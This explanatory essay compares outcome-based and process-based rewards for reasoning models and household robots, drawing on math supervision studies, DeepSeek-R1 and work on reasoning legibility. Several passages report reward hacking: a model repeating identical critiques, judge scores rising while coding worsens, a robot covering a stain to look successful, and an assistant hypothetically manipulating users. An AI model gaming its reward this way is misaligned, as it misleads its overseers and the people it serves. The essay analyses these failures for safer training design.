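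The best version received process scores for the first 20 of 50 training updates, then the researchers faded them out over the next ten. On the longest kind of task, it scored 0.293 out of 1, compared with 0.201 for the outcome-only version. On the three shorter kinds, it scored at most about 10% higher than the outcome-only version.

Fading out the scores made sense because they were only a means to a better trailer. If people care about how a task is done, fading out the penalty would defeat its purpose. Once a robot stopped losing points for passing a cup across someone's face, the reward would no longer discourage it from doing so.

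*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that received a process reward for writing critiques like people's. In long training runs, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

However, models can also game learned judges of results. DeepSeek's researchers used one to score the helpfulness of R1's final responses, and found that the scores could rise while the model got worse at programming problems. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. Household robots often need a learned judge to tell whether they have succeeded, and robots trained against a fixed judge have learned to open the wrong drawer. An outcome-only reward doesn't avoid this problem unless a simple measurement can show whether the task succeeded.

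Simple measurements can also check how a task is done. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes fixed rules for checking each step of a program. Each building block has a declared input and output type, and software checks the step against these types. A force sensor with a limit of 200 newtons is a similar check for a robot, because the robot can't pass it just by looking careful.

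### Two early comparisons in mathematics

On primary-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback on its final answer, with process supervision, which gives it feedback on each step. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correct answers, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning.

In the outcome-based version, a language model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions and trained on those with the right answer. In the process-based version, it imitated complete human solutions. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose a solution. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on people's labels for each step.

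| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

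Rewarding correct answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation did, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people checking it often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

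The reward model trained only on final answers unexpectedly learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When the researchers trained the language model using this reward model instead of directly on correct answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer.

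*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution reaches the right answer, and the model gets better at checking steps as a result. But this depends on the steps determining the outcome. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In the kitchen, the cup can be carried across someone's face and still arrive, so a reward model trained only on whether it arrives wouldn't learn to detect the problem.

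Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems, a stronger model and many more labels. They trained the model that wrote the solutions only to set them out step by step, not to solve more problems. They then compared reward models that chose between its solutions. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities, so later steps couldn't make up for a bad one. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a solution a score of 0.90, but if one drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

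Using this reward model to choose solutions, the system solved 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process labels still gave better results. They think Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because that study had far fewer process labels.

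Step labels can therefore be useful even to someone who cares only about the answer. But the experiment tested them only for choosing between finished solutions, and the benefit in training could be smaller.

### What DeepSeek-R1 gained and lost

DeepSeek's researchers tried step-level reward models for training and set them aside for three reasons. First, it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it was hard to check whether a step was correct, since automatic labels could be unreliable and human labels didn't scale. Third, they found that a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it took more computing power. They agree that such judges are good at ranking finished solutions, but in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. "Inevitably" may be too strong, given that Zhao and colleagues got better results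 by gradually removing the judge.

Rewarding answers had a cost too. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which its reward did nothing to discourage. For the next model, R1, the researchers began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a reward for consistent language:

consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

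If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, this reward is 0.9. The researchers tested it on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed stable, performance in mathematics was about the same and coding was slightly worse. They kept the reward despite the slightly worse results because people prefer reasoning they can read, which is a preference about process. But the formula only counts words, so a muddled argument written entirely in English would still get the full reward if English were the target language.

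Training on the readable examples seemed to reduce accuracy more at first. An early version of R1 trained on them scored 59.0% on AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. After more training, the final R1 scored 79.8%. Starting from a human style of reasoning therefore didn't permanently lower the model's accuracy, although R1's extra training makes the comparison with R1-Zero less direct.

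### Does the reasoning stay readable?

More recent studies suggest that outcome rewards don't reliably keep reasoning readable, but don't always make it worse. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small language models on 40 kinds of problem with rewards for correct answers. They measured two things:

- **Whether the model uses its reasoning.** They cut the written reasoning short at different points and checked how much this changed the model's answer.
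- **Whether someone else can use it.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the original question. If the reasoning is complete enough, the other model should give the same answer both times.

In the main experiment, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the model usually learned just as well without writing any reasoning, so rewarding the answer did little to shape that reasoning.

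Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to have the model imitate a few good examples before outcome training. The other was to also reward the two measures, which improved both while matching the accuracy of outcome-only training. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 open models by giving the opening parts of their reasoning to weaker models and recording how often the weaker models then solved the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first for usefulness. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so the study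 can't show that outcome rewards caused the pattern.

### Why a collision is different from a wrong step

A wrong step in a derivation usually harms nobody. During R1's training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the bad ones wasted only computing time. If a robot carried the cup past someone 16 times to find the most considerate run, that person would experience the less considerate runs too. Practising in simulation avoids this, but a simulator won't show whether a real person minds how the robot moves.

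The person in the chair also can't ignore the robot's arm the way a reader can skip a model's reasoning and use only its answer. People can reread a model's whole derivation later, even though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they can review only the parts of a robot's run that a sensor recorded.

Bad conduct can even improve a physical result. Run B, for example, strained the cabinet but delivered the cup sooner. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and process feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. They suggest that the two could disagree if an assistant raised users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

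A robot might learn to make the result look better without improving it. If its reward comes from a photograph of the table, putting a placemat over a stain earns the same reward as cleaning it. Uesato and colleagues argue that rating each action separately reduces this incentive, because an action then earns no reward for influencing later ratings.

Being able to undo mistakes matters more here than whether the agent is a language model or a robot. Zhao and colleagues' editing agent worked in a fresh workspace for every task, so its mistakes could be discarded. But a language model that deletes someone's only copy of a file or sends an email is in much the same position as a robot.

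### Three conditions and three tasks

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available. For a robot, a reward for the result is likely to be enough under these conditions:

1. Every effect that anyone cares about shows in the final observation, which may include a clock, a battery reading or an inspection as well as a photograph.
2. The robot has only a few feasible ways to do the task, or something else already rules out the bad ones.
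3. The robot's work affects nobody along the way.

Taken literally, the first condition would be enough, because a fright is an effect somebody cares about. But designers can't list every effect in advance, and the other two conditions limit the harm from the ones they forget.

A robot arm that sorts parts in a closed cell comes close to meeting all three conditions. A fence keeps people out, a switch stops the arm if someone opens the door, and the controller limits its speed and force. A camera can count the parts in each bin. The designer can reward each correctly sorted part, deduct for the time and electricity used, and let the robot find its own method, even if it moves in a way no person would. The first condition needs some care, since a brittle part may have a crack that the camera can't see. Testing a sample of the sorted parts would address this better than paying people to label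 the arm's movements.

**Clearing a table during dinner** fails all three conditions. The final image shows whether the plates reached the kitchen and whether any broke. It doesn't show whether the robot reached across a guest, interrupted a story or took a plate from someone who was still eating. The robot can also choose from many routes and moments, and speed limits would rule out few of the rude ones. It needs limits on force and distance, and some way to tell whether a guest has finished. But once the plates are in the kitchen and nobody is nearby, it may be enough to reward a properly loaded dishwasher with nothing broken. So a designer can apply the conditions to each part of a task separately.

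**Helping a patient out of bed** also fails all three, and the harm can be much worse. A photograph of the patient sitting safely in a chair doesn't show whether the robot pulled on a sore shoulder, moved too fast for someone who was dizzy, or left them exposed to people in the corridor. Bruises may appear only the next day. There are many ways to lift a person, and even a strict force limit would allow some that are painful or humiliating. The robot also can't learn by trial and error on patients.

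The patient may want a different result partway through the task. If they feel faint halfway up and ask to lie down again, the robot should help them back into bed, but that would be a failure under a reward for reaching the chair. The robot should therefore have to stop or turn back whenever the patient asks, without penalty.
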